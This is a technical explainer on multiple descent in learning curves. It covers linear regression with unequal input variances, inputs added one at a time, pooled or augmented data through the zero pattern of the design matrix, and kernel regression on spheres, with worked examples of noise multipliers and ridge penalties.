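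In the 30-input example, with the target in the weak inputs and σ² = 0.05, the best penalty drops from about 1,050 at n = 15 to about 1.5 at n = 25. At n = 15 it lowers the error from 1.67 to 0.99, which is barely better than always predicting zero. At n = 25 it lowers the error from 0.87 to 0.77. A single fixed λ would be far from the best for at least one of these sample sizes.

Mel and Ganguli also examined how the error with tuned λ depends on which input directions the target lies in. If the target's variance is spread evenly over all directions, inputs of equal variance give the lowest error. If the inputs have unequal variances, the error is lowest when the target lies in the strongest directions. Such a target leaves little effective noise in the weak block.

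### As many peaks as one likes, without label noise

Bodin and Macris (2022), in *Gradient Flow in the Gaussian Covariate Model*, solved a case with any number of blocks and no label noise. Their K blocks are equal in size, and the inputs in each block are weaker than those in the block before by a constant factor. Every direction contributes equally to the target, whose total variance is 1. When the factor is very large and there is no ridge penalty, the error for r = n/d between k/K and (k + 1)/K is

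error ≈ r(1 − r) / [K · (r − k/K) · ((k + 1)/K − r)] − r

The denominator is zero at every multiple of 1/K. At r = 0 and r = 1, the factor r(1 − r) in the numerator is also zero and cancels the divergence, so the error diverges only at the multiples in between. K blocks therefore give K − 1 peaks, with none at n = d. Bodin and Macris plotted the curves for three and four blocks, with variances 10,000 times apart and a very small ridge penalty.

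For 100 inputs in two such blocks, the formula gives an error without label noise of 1.25 at n = 25, 5.05 at n = 45, 4.95 at n = 55, 0.75 at n = 75 and 0.11 at n = 95. Label noise of variance 0.2 adds 1.8 at n = 45 and 4.0 at n = 95, which is about a quarter of the total error just before the first threshold and almost all of it just before the second.

The model does badly over most of such a curve. With three blocks, its error halfway between the two peaks is 2.5, while always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The model does better than predicting zero only when n is above about 0.82d. This is because the target depends as much on the weakest inputs as on the strongest, so at the first peak the effective noise has twice the variance of the part the model is learning.

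The solution of Bodin and Macris also covers the whole course of training under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. By time t, gradient flow has completed a fraction 1 − exp(−γ²t) of the fit along a direction with singular value γ. At t = 1, that is 63% for γ² = 1 and 1% for γ² = 0.01. The coefficients that produce a later peak come from small singular values, so that peak takes longer to form.

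In the example with three blocks whose variances are 100 times apart, the peak at n = d/3 forms first, and the one at n = 2d/3 is complete only after t = 10,000. Stopping early therefore works somewhat like a ridge penalty. At n = d, the test error rises and falls repeatedly during a single training run because the blocks develop at different speeds.

Bodin and Macris also tested the approach on a real task, using a linear model to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Their predicted curves matched the averages of 10 to 20 training runs. A double-descent shape emerged as training went on, whereas their designed examples had several peaks.

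### Adding inputs one at a time

Chen and colleagues design their curves by keeping the sample fixed and increasing the number of inputs. At each step, the target depends only on the inputs revealed so far.

Chen and colleagues prove that if d is less than n, adding an input coordinate never lowers the average error, whatever the coordinate's distribution. A least-squares prediction at a test input x is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights zᵢ must satisfy Σ zᵢxᵢ = x, and least squares uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares. Label noise adds σ² Σ zᵢ² to the error. A new coordinate adds a condition on the weights, which cannot lower the smallest possible sum. The left half of the curve therefore has no U shape. A suitable new coordinate can raise the error by any chosen amount.

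From d = n + 8 onwards, the error can increase or decrease (the 8 is a technical requirement of the proof). The reasons are easiest to see in the simplest version, where the labels are pure noise.

Adding an input drawn from a bell curve lowers the error if its standard deviation, τ, is small enough. On average, the new input acts like an extra ridge penalty of τ², which reduces the error from noise by an amount proportional to τ². But the model also gives the new input a coefficient that reflects only noise. That coefficient is proportional to τ, and so is the value of the input in a test example, so their product adds a squared error proportional to τ⁴. When τ is small, τ⁴ is much smaller than τ² (0.0001 versus 0.01 at τ = 0.1), so the reduction outweighs the added error.

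An input drawn from an equal mixture of three bell curves, centred at −μ, 0 and μ, can raise the error instead. All n training values come from the middle curve with probability 1/3ⁿ, which is one in 59,049 for ten training examples. The model then fits a coefficient to noise with no large input values in the training data, and a test example from one of the outer curves multiplies that coefficient by about ±μ. The squared error grows as μ², so a large enough μ can raise the average error by any amount, however rare the event. A learning curve that averages over training sets can therefore rise steeply because of samples that an experimenter would almost never draw.

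Suitable values of τ and μ at each step therefore give any sequence of rises and falls. Chen and colleagues note that the same data can also give different curves if the inputs appear in a different order.

Chen and colleagues prove that the result also holds for nonzero targets whose true coefficients are drawn at random from a normal distribution, provided its standard deviation ρ is small enough. The largest ρ for which they can guarantee a fall in the curve is proportional to the standard deviation of the label noise. These designed curves therefore come from fitting noise, with at most a weak target present, whereas the peaks of Bodin and Macris occur without label noise and come from a target that the model has not yet learned.

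The theorem shows that linear regression can produce a complicated curve, but not that ordinary data are likely to produce one, because the distribution of each new input has to be chosen to suit the inputs already present. Chen and colleagues conclude that the simpler curves seen in practice arise from a poorly understood interaction between typical data and the inductive biases of the learning algorithm. When the new parameters are random features, which are fixed random combinations of the inputs, they cannot be designed to produce peaks. In that setting, *Anisotropic Random Feature Regression in High Dimensions* reports that unequal input variances can produce several peaks as the sample grows, but at most one as the model grows.

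A learning curve with several peaks also requires gaps between the variances of the input directions, which many real datasets lack. Atanasov and colleagues consider variances that decline smoothly, with the k-th largest proportional to 1/kᵃ, as researchers have found in image data. If a is above 1 and n is far below the number of inputs, q settles at a constant instead of approaching 1. For a = 2 the constant is one half, so label noise of variance σ² adds about σ² to the error at every sample size in this range, which raises the curve without creating a peak.

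## Linear regression on augmented or pooled data

So far, every training example has been drawn independently from the same distribution. Real training sets often break both conditions, for example when someone pools records from several sources or adds altered copies of each example (data augmentation). Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* that either practice can add peaks to the learning curve of linear regression with a ridge penalty close to zero, and they give a rule for where the peaks fall.

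### The variance profile

The variance profile is a table with one row per training example and one column per input coordinate. Each entry is the variance of that example's value at that coordinate. In the previous two sections every example followed the same distribution, so all the rows were identical. Here the rows may differ, and some entries may be zero. If an entry is zero, the example's value at that coordinate is always 0, so the example gives no direct information about that coordinate's coefficient. An example "covers" a coordinate if the entry is above zero.

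The theory treats the values in the table as independent Gaussians with mean zero. It also applies when the examples have different covariances but the same principal directions, because using those directions as the coordinates puts the inputs in this form.

Suppose a training set pools 200 examples from source 1 with 300 from source 2. Type A coordinates vary only in source 1, type B only in source 2, and type C in both.

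| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 examples from source 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 300 examples from source 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Pairing examples with coordinates

Whether the fit has bias along a coordinate depends only on which entries of the data matrix are zero. Suppose we pair coordinates with examples that are nonzero there, using each coordinate and example at most once, and make as many pairs as possible. There are usually several ways to do this, and if any of them leaves out a given coordinate, the fit has bias along that coordinate, even as the penalty goes to zero.

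The variance peaks depend on the coordinates without bias and the examples that cover only those coordinates. Each of these coordinates can be paired with a different example that covers it. The variance grows without limit if some group of these coordinates is covered by exactly as many of these examples as it has members, and stays finite otherwise.

The next table applies the rule to the two sources as the number of coordinates, p, grows. The last column is the factor by which the fit multiplies the noise variance σ², calculated from the large-sample equations of Huang, Ye and colleagues. The test and training examples come from the same mixture of sources.

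| p | A, C, B | Coordinates with bias | Group without slack | Noise multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100, 100, 100 | none | none | 1.55 |
| 400 | 200, 100, 100 | none | 200 A coordinates, 200 examples | infinite |
| 500 | 300, 100, 100 | A | none | 3.2 |
| 600 | 300, 100, 200 | A | 300 B and C coordinates, 300 examples | infinite |
| 700 | 300, 100, 300 | all | none | 3.1 |

At p = 400, source 2 has more than enough examples to determine the B and C coefficients, but only the 200 examples from source 1 give information about the 200 A coefficients. This is an ordinary interpolation threshold inside one part of the data. At p = 600, there are more A coefficients than source 1 examples, so the model can fit source 1's labels exactly whatever the C coefficients are. Source 1 therefore no longer helps to estimate the C coefficients, and the 300 B and C coefficients have to be determined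 from the 300 examples in source 2 alone. There is no peak at p = 500, where p = n and one would expect the usual one.

Huang, Ye and colleagues tested the rule with two equal groups of examples. In their set-up, 45% of the directions vary only in group 1, 10% vary in both groups, and a share ρ varies only in group 2. At ρ = 0.15 the rule predicts peaks at p = 1.11n and p = 2n. As ρ rises, the peak at the larger p moves down until the two merge at ρ = 0.35. The simulated curves followed this pattern and barely changed when a heavy-tailed distribution replaced the Gaussian one.

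### What label noise contributes

Huang, Ye and colleagues split the error as Chen and colleagues do, so the variance is σ² times a factor that depends only on the inputs. The infinite peaks occur where this factor becomes infinite, and they vanish when σ² = 0, whatever the pattern of zeros.

The bias, by contrast, can never exceed ‖β‖², the squared length of the true parameter vector, times the largest average variance of any direction. In the example this limit is ‖β‖². The bias at p = 500 comes from the 300 A coordinates, where 200 examples leave a third of the target's variance unlearned. The limit also applies to the peaks that Bodin and Macris found without label noise, but it is very loose there because the weak inputs have very large true coefficients.

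A ridge penalty controls these peaks too. *High-dimensional analysis of ridge regression for non-identically distributed data* (Bigot, Dabo and Male, 2024) proves that the best penalty is the same for every variance profile, provided the true coefficients are random with equal variance. It is pσ²/‖β‖², as for identically distributed inputs. The paper's formula also implies that this penalty never gives a higher error than always predicting zero. For the two sources at p = 400, with σ² = 0.2 and ‖β‖ = 1, the best penalty is 80, which reduces the error from infinity to about 0.21. Always predicting zero gives an error of 0.60.

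### Augmented copies

Augmented copies of one training example depend on each other, so the variance profile does not apply to them directly. A change of variables solves this. Replacing two copies x and x′ by (x + x′)/√2 and (x − x′)/√2, and transforming their labels the same way, leaves the sum of squared errors unchanged for any choice of parameters, so the fit is the same. With k copies, each example becomes one row proportional to the average of its copies and k − 1 rows made of differences between them.

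The zeros come from whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged. Huang, Ye and colleagues divide the p coordinates into blocks of b neighbours and shuffle the values within each block, independently for every copy. If a block of two holds the values 3 and 5, each copy has either (3, 5) or (5, 3). The sum is 8 in all of them, so the differences between copies are always zero along the direction of the block sum. For n original examples with independent inputs of variance 1, the profile is:

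| | p/b block sums | Other p − p/b directions |
|---|---|---|
| n average rows | k | 1 |
| n(k − 1) difference rows | 0 | 1 |

Only the n average rows cover the block sums, so slack reaches zero when p/b = n. Beyond that point the rule excludes the block sums and the average rows, and slack reaches zero again when the number of other directions equals the number of difference rows. With n = 100 and five copies, blocks of 2 give thresholds at p = 200 and p = 800, and blocks of 3 at p = 300 and p = 600.

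The experiment also used 100 original examples, five copies of each, and blocks of 2 or 3. The true coefficients were all equal, so shuffling did not change the correct answer. Without augmentation, the test error had a single peak, at p = n, and shuffling with either block size added more peaks. The proof does not cover this case, because shuffled copies are not jointly Gaussian, but Huang, Ye and colleagues conjecture that the same behaviour carries over.

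In the experiment, every copy got a fresh label, made of the true value plus a new random error. Huang, Ye and colleagues note that this makes the extra peak more pronounced than reusing the original label does. The change of variables explains why. If all five copies share one label, they also share its error, which cancels in the differences. The difference rows then contain no label noise to amplify when they run out of slack, and all of the noise goes into the average rows.

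People normally reuse the original label for each copy, since a fresh one would require a new measurement or knowledge of the true function. The peak at the larger p is thus partly a product of the experimental design. It would matter more in practice where an imperfect labeller, human or automatic, labels each copy separately.

Augmentation can also move a peak instead of adding one. If the copies differ along every direction, the profile has no zeros, and the only threshold is at p = nk, the total number of copies. In *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*, Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022) found that augmentation with five copies per example smoothed the error around p = n and produced a new peak at p = 5n. When the copies differ only slightly, the difference rows contain small values in every direction, which act much like a ridge penalty while p is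 well below nk. At p = nk, the model has as many parameters as there are copies, and this protection fails. Making a fixed number of copies before training may therefore cause a peak at a model size that would be safe without augmentation.

### Real and generated gene data

Samples from a generative model often vary in fewer directions than the real data, so adding them to a training set can create zeros in the profile. Huang, Ye and colleagues tested this on 9,920 gene-expression profiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour and normal-tissue samples. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce artificial samples like the real ones, and generated another 9,920 profiles with it. Each profile covers 20,531 genes, but the generated profiles vary in at most 1,024 directions because the generator's last hidden layer has 1,024 units and feeds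 a linear output.

The experiment used the 6,144 strongest principal components of the real data as inputs, with training sets of different sizes drawn at random from the combined pool of 19,840 examples. The artificial labels were a linear function of the inputs with equal coefficients, plus noise. The test error, averaged over 60 training sets at each size, had two peaks.

The matching rule suggests roughly where to expect the peaks. About half of each training set is real. If the generated half covers 1,024 directions, only the real half covers the other 5,120, and the number of real examples equals the number of those directions when the training set has about 10,240 examples in total. In smaller training sets, the generated half must determine its 1,024 directions on its own, and it has as many examples as directions at a total of about 2,048. The usual threshold, n = 6,144, lies between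 these two sizes.

These figures are only rough estimates because the experiment does not match the theory exactly. The 500 strongest principal components account for nearly all of the variance in the generated profiles, so many of the 1,024 directions have almost no variance. Using 500 instead of 1,024 changes the estimates to about 11,300 and 1,000 examples. Because the labels are artificial, it is also unclear how large the peaks would be for a real medical prediction.

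### Unequal covariances without zeros

If the profile has no zeros, all n examples cover every coordinate, and slack reaches zero only when p = n. Huang, Ye and colleagues conclude that the peak at p = n is the only one when the covariances have full rank (some variance in every direction) and share the same principal directions, however unequal the covariances are. They conjecture that the same holds when the directions differ between examples. They argue that the equations describing such data are as stable as those for equal variances, but a proof would need error bounds that still hold as the ridge penalty goes to zero.

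One simulation used three groups of 50 examples each. In every group, half of the directions had variance 1 and half had variance 0.1, and the directions were rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees in the three groups. The error had one peak, at p = 150. Pooling by itself does not add peaks. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (Song, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2024) fitted the minimum-norm solution to data pooled from two tasks, and its numerical examples still showed ordinary double descent.

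The claim that unequal full-rank covariances leave only one peak is correct for infinite peaks but too strong for finite ones. Mel and Ganguli found several peaks for widely separated variances, and their inputs also had full rank and shared the same directions. The matching rule locates only the points where the noise multiplier becomes infinite as the penalty vanishes. With strong and weak inputs, that happens only at the last peak, because the earlier ones stay finite as long as the weak variances are above zero. The simulation with three groups used a variance ratio of 10, which is too small to show much about widely separated scales.

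Huang, Ye and colleagues examined the transition by replacing the zeros with a small variance. As this variance shrank, the peaks approached those seen with exact zeros. At moderate values, the peaks were softer. How small the variance must be for the rule to work is still an open theoretical question.

Bigot and colleagues had already found two peaks with a variance profile that has no zeros. In their example, 25 of the 100 training examples have variance 0.0005 along the first quarter of the coordinates and variance 1 along the rest, and the other 75 examples have the two values swapped. Treating 0.0005 as zero, the matching rule gives thresholds at about p = 33 and p = 300. In their simulations, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the sample covariance (the smallest nonzero squared singular value of the input matrix, divided by n) stayed close to zero from about p = 25 to p = 300. A fit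 without a ridge penalty is therefore vulnerable to label noise throughout that range, not only near p = n.

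## Kernel regression on inputs spread evenly over a sphere

In linear regression, an early peak needs widely separated input variances, which the examples so far had built in. Kernel regression can have an early peak without them. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, so their variance is the same in every direction, and the similarity k(x, z) depends only on the angle between x and z. This holds for Gaussian kernels and for the NTK of an ordinary fully connected network. The modes then fall into groups whose sizes are about d, d²/2, d³/6 and so on, and the test error can peak once for each group.

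### Why the modes come in groups

The modes of such a kernel are polynomials in the coordinates of the input. The simplest are the d coordinates themselves, x₁ to x_d. Rotating the sphere preserves the angle between any two points, so it leaves the kernel unchanged. A rotation can turn x₁ into x₂, or into any other linear function of the same size, so all d linear modes have the same strength. By the same argument, all the quadratic modes have the same strength as each other, as do all the cubic modes, and so on.

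When d = 100, there are 100 linear modes and 5,049 quadratic modes. The quadratic modes consist of 4,950 products of two different coordinates and 99 modes from the 100 squares, because the squares sum to a constant on a sphere. The cubic group has 171,600 modes. In general, the group of degree k has roughly dᵏ/k! modes when d is large.

The modes in each group share a total strength. If the kernel is a power series in t, the cosine of the angle between the two inputs, then for large d the total strength of the degree-k group is the coefficient of tᵏ. For the kernel eᵗ, the totals for degrees 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1/2 and 1/6. The strengths of single modes differ much more, because groups of higher degree contain many more modes. With d = 100, a linear mode has strength 0.01, a quadratic one about 0.0001 and a cubic one about 0.000001.

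### Learning one group at a time

With 150 training examples and d = 100, the kernel has 1.5 examples per linear mode but only 0.03 per quadratic mode, so it is in the linear learning stage. The higher groups supply the effective ridge because they add to each example's similarity with itself but almost nothing to the similarity between different examples. Two random points on this sphere typically have a cosine of about ±0.1. Their similarity through the quadratic group is about 1.4% of a point's similarity with itself, and through the cubic group about 0.2%.

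Lower groups also add little error. At n = 5,000 there are 50 examples for every linear mode, so the errors in the linear coefficients have mostly averaged out. The problem then reduces to regression on one group of M equally strong modes, with s = n/M examples per mode. This is the linear regression problem with a single peak, so each learning stage can have at most one peak.

As before, small singular values cause the peak. The table has one row per example and one column per mode in the group. If its entries were independent random numbers, its squared singular values divided by n would lie between (1 − √(M/n))² and (1 + √(M/n))² for a large table with n ≥ M. This range is 0.09 to 2.9 at n = 2M and 0 to 4 at n = M. The entries are far from independent, since all 5,049 quadratic entries in a row come from the same 100 coordinates. The values still have the same distribution as they would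 with independent entries, as Misiakiewicz proved in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime* (2022) and Xiao, Hu and colleagues proved in *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression* (2023).

The error plateaus between stages. If the target has variance 1 in each of the linear, quadratic and cubic groups, then for very large d the error starts at 3, drops to 2 once n is well beyond d, to 1 once n is well beyond d²/2, and to 0 after the cubic stage. Any peaks occur at the edges of these steps.

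### The error formula

Canatar and colleagues derived a formula for any kernel and any distribution of inputs. Let ηᵢ be the strength of mode i and tᵢ the variance of the target along it. Then

error = [Σ tᵢκ²/(κ + nηᵢ)² + σ²γ] / (1 − γ)

κ = λ + Σ κηᵢ/(κ + nηᵢ)

γ = n Σ ηᵢ²/(κ + nηᵢ)²

(In linear regression γ stood for a singular value. Here it is the sum above.)

Both quantities are easier to understand in terms of fᵢ = nηᵢ/(κ + nηᵢ), the fraction of mode i that the average fit has learned. The equation for κ becomes κ = λ + Σ ηᵢ(1 − fᵢ), so the total smoothing κ is the explicit penalty λ plus the sum of the modes' strengths, each multiplied by the fraction of that mode still unlearned. The other quantity is γ = (1/n) Σ fᵢ². With 1,000 examples, if the fit has learned 100 modes fully and the rest not at all, γ is 0.1.

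The formula is the same as for linear regression with unequal input variances, except that mode strengths replace the variances. Here κ is n times the cut-off variance c, and γ is the same as q. Without label noise, the relative error on mode i is κ²/(κ + nηᵢ)² divided by 1 − γ, so a stronger mode has a lower relative error than a weaker one at every sample size.

Label noise contributes σ² times the noise multiplier γ/(1 − γ). The multiplier is 0.11 at γ = 0.1, 1 at γ = 0.5, and 9 at γ = 0.9.

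### The formula within one stage

When d is large and n is comparable to the size of one group, the sums simplify. Every fᵢ is 1 in the lower groups, which nevertheless add almost nothing to γ because they have few modes compared with n. Every fᵢ is 0 in the higher groups. Let t be the variance of the target in the group that the kernel is learning, and u its variance in all the higher groups together. The error is then

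error = t · (κ² + vs) / ((κ + s)² − s) + u

κ = ½[1 + r − s + √((1 + r − s)² + 4rs)]

v = (σ² + u)/t

r = (λ + total strength of the higher groups)/(total strength of this group)

Here κ is measured in units of the group's strength. The fraction is the single-peak formula from linear regression with equal input directions, with v in place of σ² and r in place of λ. So v is the effective noise, measured relative to the part of the target being learned, and r is the effective ridge. The extra term u is the part of the target that can be learned only in later stages.

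All the known results about the single peak also apply here. The error rises somewhere within the stage only if v exceeds the threshold g(r), which equals 2r + 1 when r is 1 or more. The best effective ridge is r = v at every sample size within the stage.

### How high the peaks are

Within one stage, γ = s/(κ + s)². To find its maximum, write κ + s as y√s. The equation for κ becomes

y + 1/y = (1 + r + s)/√s

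and γ is 1/y². The right-hand side is smallest at s = 1 + r, where it equals 2√(1 + r), and this gives y = √r + √(r + 1). The largest γ is therefore

γ = 1/(√r + √(r + 1))²

and the largest noise multiplier, γ/(1 − γ), simplifies to ½(√(1 + 1/r) − 1). It depends on nothing except the effective ridge. For small r it is close to 1/(2√r), so it grows without limit as the smoothing disappears. The peak in the multiplier is at s = 1 + r, slightly beyond the usual threshold. Misiakiewicz and Xiao and colleagues place it at s = 1, which is accurate when r is small.

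How quickly the group strengths fall with degree determines r. Suppose there is no ridge penalty. If the strengths fall as k⁻² (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on), the higher groups add up to 0.645 in the linear stage, against a strength of 1 for the linear group. If they fall as k⁻⁴ (1, 1/16, 1/81 and so on), the higher groups add up to only 0.082.

| Stage | Modes at d = 100 | r for k⁻² | Largest noise multiplier for k⁻² | r for k⁻⁴ | Largest noise multiplier for k⁻⁴ |
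|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 0.645 | 0.30 | 0.082 | 1.31 |
| Quadratic | 5,049 | 1.58 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Cubic | 171,600 | 2.55 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.31 |

Kernels whose strengths decay fast therefore peak more strongly. The later stages peak less strongly because the strengths k⁻² and k⁻⁴ fall more gradually as k grows, so the higher groups together are stronger relative to the current one. Canatar and colleagues drew both conclusions for power laws in general.

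The two kernels can behave differently on the same data. For a linear target of variance 1, label noise of variance 1 and d = 100, the one-stage formula gives the k⁻² kernel an error that falls from 0.79 at n = 50 to 0.64 at n = 100 and 0.43 at n = 200. The k⁻⁴ kernel's error rises from 1.13 to 1.44 and then falls to 0.77 at the same sample sizes. The threshold on v is about 2.24 for the k⁻² kernel and 0.49 for the k⁻⁴ kernel, so v = 1 lies between them.

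Fast decay also has a benefit, because less smoothing makes learning faster. Setting f = ½ in the one-stage equations gives s = r + ½. On average, the k⁻⁴ kernel learns half of a linear target after about 58 examples, and the k⁻² kernel after about 115.

For a Gaussian kernel, the width ω sets how fast the group strengths decay. If the inputs have length √d and the kernel is exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2dω²)), the strengths are proportional to (1/ω²)ᵏ/k!. At ω = 1 the effective ridge in the linear stage is 0.72 and the largest noise multiplier is 0.27. At ω = 3 the ridge falls to 0.058 and the multiplier rises to 1.64. The wider, smoother kernel amplifies noise more because a very wide Gaussian is nearly a straight line over the range of angles on the sphere, so in the linear stage it acts much like linear regression with almost no ridge.

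Canatar and colleagues tested this with Gaussian kernels of several widths on spherical inputs with d = 100, averaging over 100 training sets. The measured errors followed the theoretical curves. The peaks occurred where n was near the size of a group, and they shrank as the effective ridge grew.

### How much of a peak is label noise

A kernel's learning curve can peak even with clean labels, because the unlearned part of the target acts as noise. For the k⁻⁴ kernel, this happens in the linear stage if the nonlinear part of the target makes up more than about a third of the target's variance.

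Xiao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no label noise and no ridge penalty. Their target had variance 1/k² in the degree-k group for k from 1 to 7, and the kernel's group strengths fell by a constant factor G from each degree to the next. For such a kernel, the effective ridge is about 1/(G − 1) in the early stages, and the largest noise multiplier is about ½(√G − 1), which is 0.2 at G = 2, 0.9 at G = 8, 2.3 at G = 32 and 5.2 at G = 128. In their plots, the error had several peaks at G = 32 and G = 128 and fell steadily at G = 2 and G = 8.

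At G = 32, the one-stage formula gives an error of 1.51 with no training data, about 1.40 at s = 0.3 and about 1.79 at s = 1. The error then falls towards a plateau at 0.51. The rise comes entirely from the quadratic and higher parts of the target, which have a total variance of 0.51. Adding label noise of variance 0.2 would raise the error at s = 1 to about 2.25. As the kernel learned more of the target, label noise would make up a growing share of the effective noise, from 28% in the linear stage to 43% in the quadratic stage and 57% in the cubic stage.

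The learning curve at G = 8 falls steadily. No peak is expected in the linear stage, where v is 0.51 and the threshold is about 0.76. In the quadratic stage v is about 1.05, above the threshold, and the formula for infinite d predicts a small rise of about 0.03. The plotted experiment used a convolutional kernel with 84 linear modes and only 624 quadratic ones, so the stages probably overlapped enough to hide this rise.

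A stage is most vulnerable to label noise when the kernel has nothing to learn in it. Suppose the target is purely linear with variance 1, the label noise has variance 0.2, and the kernel is the k⁻⁴ kernel with d = 100. The linear stage has no peak, because v = 0.2 is below 0.49. After that stage the kernel has learned the whole target, but it can still fit the noise with its 5,049 quadratic modes. According to the full formula, the error rises from about 0.045 at n = 1,000 to about 0.11 at n = 6,650, entirely because of label noise.

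### Bounds, calculations and proofs

Three kinds of results support this picture. The earliest is an upper bound by Liang, Rakhlin and Zhai for kernels that depend on the dot product of the inputs. Misiakiewicz explains that if n = d^a, where d is the dimension and a is not a whole number, the bound on the variance goes to zero as d grows, so the variance does too. When a is a whole number, the bound is uninformative. The bound on the bias also requires a strong condition on the target, but the inputs need not lie exactly on a sphere.

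The formula of Canatar and colleagues gives a value instead of a bound, but it relies on the replica method from statistical physics, which includes steps that nobody has justified in general. The method requires the average of log Z over all training sets, where Z is a certain sum over possible fits. That average is difficult to compute, but the average of Z^m is easier because, for whole numbers m, it describes m copies of the model trained on the same data. One computes the average of Z^m for whole numbers m, extends the formula to fractions and lets m go to zero. Canatar and colleagues also assume that the copies are interchangeable and that a sum of many modes at a random input behaves like a Gaussian variable. Atanasov and colleagues derive the same results in a few lines from random matrix theory without using copies, but they keep the Gaussian assumption.

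Ghorbani and co-workers first proved what happens between the stages. When a is not a whole number, kernel regression fits the best polynomial approximation whose degree is a rounded down, and none of the rest of the target. In 2022, Misiakiewicz proved what happens at the stages themselves, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere or over the corners of a cube. On the cube, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, the modes are products of different coordinates, and the groups of degree 1, 2 and 3 contain 100, 4,950 and 161,700 modes at d = 100. The proof splits the table of similarities between examples into a low-degree part that the model fits completely, a high-degree part that is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, and the group being learned, whose singular values are distributed as if its entries were independent.

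The resulting error agrees with the one-stage formula, including the possible peaks with clean labels. Misiakiewicz also proved that kernel regression has the same error in the limit as linear regression on independent Gaussian inputs whose variances equal the mode strengths. This justifies the Gaussian assumption for inputs spread evenly over a sphere.

Xiao and colleagues independently proved the formula for the sphere and extended it to convolutional kernels with one hidden layer, which compare two images patch by patch. With six patches of 14 inputs each, the convolutional kernel has 6 × 104 = 624 modes in its quadratic group, while an ordinary kernel on the same 84 inputs has 3,569. The convolutional kernel therefore reaches its quadratic stage with about a sixth of the data, if the target involves no products of inputs from different patches.

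Both proofs hold in the limit of large d, for targets whose coefficients in the current and higher groups are random. For one fixed target, the result for quadratic and higher stages depends on a stronger statement about the random matrices, which Misiakiewicz left open. In simulations by Xiao and colleagues, results for single random targets followed the formula closely, and the scatter shrank as n grew.

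Another restriction is that the inputs are spread perfectly evenly. *A Geometrical Analysis of Kernel Ridge Regression and its Applications* (2024) proves that multiple descent can still occur with sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than a bell curve's. But *Learning between the peaks* (2026) reports that strongly unequal input variances flatten the peaks.

The rule dᵏ/k! for the positions of the peaks is also accurate only in the limit of large d. For d = 24, it puts the first four peaks at 24, 288, 2,304 and 13,824 examples. Xiao and colleagues found that the running total of modes is more accurate, because the lower groups use up some of the examples. The exact group sizes are 24, 299, 2,576 and 17,250, so the running totals are 24, 323, 2,899 and 20,149, and the rule is too low by almost a third for the fourth peak. With this correction and the contributions from all stages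 added together, the predictions matched simulations well at d = 24. There were visible differences at d = 10 and almost none at d = 60, though memory limited the d = 60 simulations to the stages up to the quadratic one.

### Removing the peaks with a ridge penalty

An explicit penalty λ adds to the effective ridge of every stage, but it has more effect on weaker groups. A penalty of 0.001 changes almost nothing in a stage whose group has strength 1, whereas it dominates in a stage whose group has strength 0.00001. The peaks at large sample sizes come from the weak groups, so these peaks disappear first as λ increases.

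Xiao and colleagues showed this with one kernel and five penalties:

| Ridge penalty λ | Number of peaks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.0000001 | 3 |
| 0.00001 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 |

Each hundredfold increase in the penalty removed one peak. The paper's rule of thumb is that a penalty about as large as a group's total strength removes that group's peak. Together, these suggest that the kernel's group strengths also fall by a factor of roughly a hundred with each degree.

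The largest penalty in the table, λ = 0.1, removes every peak but considerably increases the data needed to learn the quadratic part of the target. Suppose the group strengths are 1, 1/128, 1/128² and so on, as in the most extreme of their other experiments. The effective ridge in the quadratic stage is then about 12.8, so by the rule s = r + ½, learning half of the quadratic part takes about 13 examples per quadratic mode. Without the penalty it takes about half an example per mode, so this fixed λ multiplies the data needed by about 26.

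In a single stage the best choice is r = v, which means

λ = (strength of this group) × (σ² + u)/t − (total strength of the higher groups)

For the linear target with noise variance 0.2, the best penalty λ in the linear stage is 0.2 − 0.082 = 0.118 for the k⁻⁴ kernel and 0.2 − 0.645 = −0.445 for the k⁻² kernel. The k⁻² kernel already smooths too much without a penalty, so any positive λ increases its error in that stage.

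The same λ = 0.118 helps the k⁻⁴ kernel in the quadratic stage, where it raises r from 0.32 to 2.2 and reduces the largest error due to noise from about 0.10 to 0.02. Because the target has no quadratic part, a larger penalty would work even better in that stage, up to the point where it interferes with the linear modes. If the target had a strong quadratic part, the best penalty would be much smaller.

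### Images

Real image data do not have such neatly separated groups. Xiao and colleagues computed the mode strengths of the NTK on CIFAR-10 for a fully connected network and two convolutional ones. The strengths declined without large gaps, and all three learning curves fell steadily. They see this as a remaining difference between their theory and natural data.

Label noise can still produce a peak on images. When Canatar and colleagues fitted a narrow Gaussian kernel with a ridge penalty of 0.01 to MNIST and CIFAR-10 and added label noise of variance 0.5, the error rose to a peak and then fell on both datasets. They repeated the training 150 times to separate bias from variance, and the bias fell steadily, so the peak came entirely from variance. Their formula, with mode strengths computed from the images, matched the measured errors closely. Only the division into separate stages requires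 inputs on a sphere, so the formula also applies to other inputs.

### Wide networks

The NTK of a fully connected network depends only on the angle between inputs of equal length, so the stages should also appear when very wide networks are trained. The explicit penalty is zero there, and all of the smoothing comes from the higher groups. Canatar and colleagues found that in networks with rectifier units, which output zero for negative inputs, the mode strengths fall more slowly as the network gets deeper. Deeper networks therefore have a larger effective ridge in the early stages, and their kernels amplify noise less.

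A test of the theory used a two-layer network with 50,000 hidden units, 25 inputs and a linear target, at several levels of label noise. At each sample size, the test averaged 15 runs of kernel regression with the NTK and, separately, 5 trained networks. The formula matched the kernel regression very well. The trained networks agreed with both up to a certain sample size, beyond which their errors departed from the predictions.

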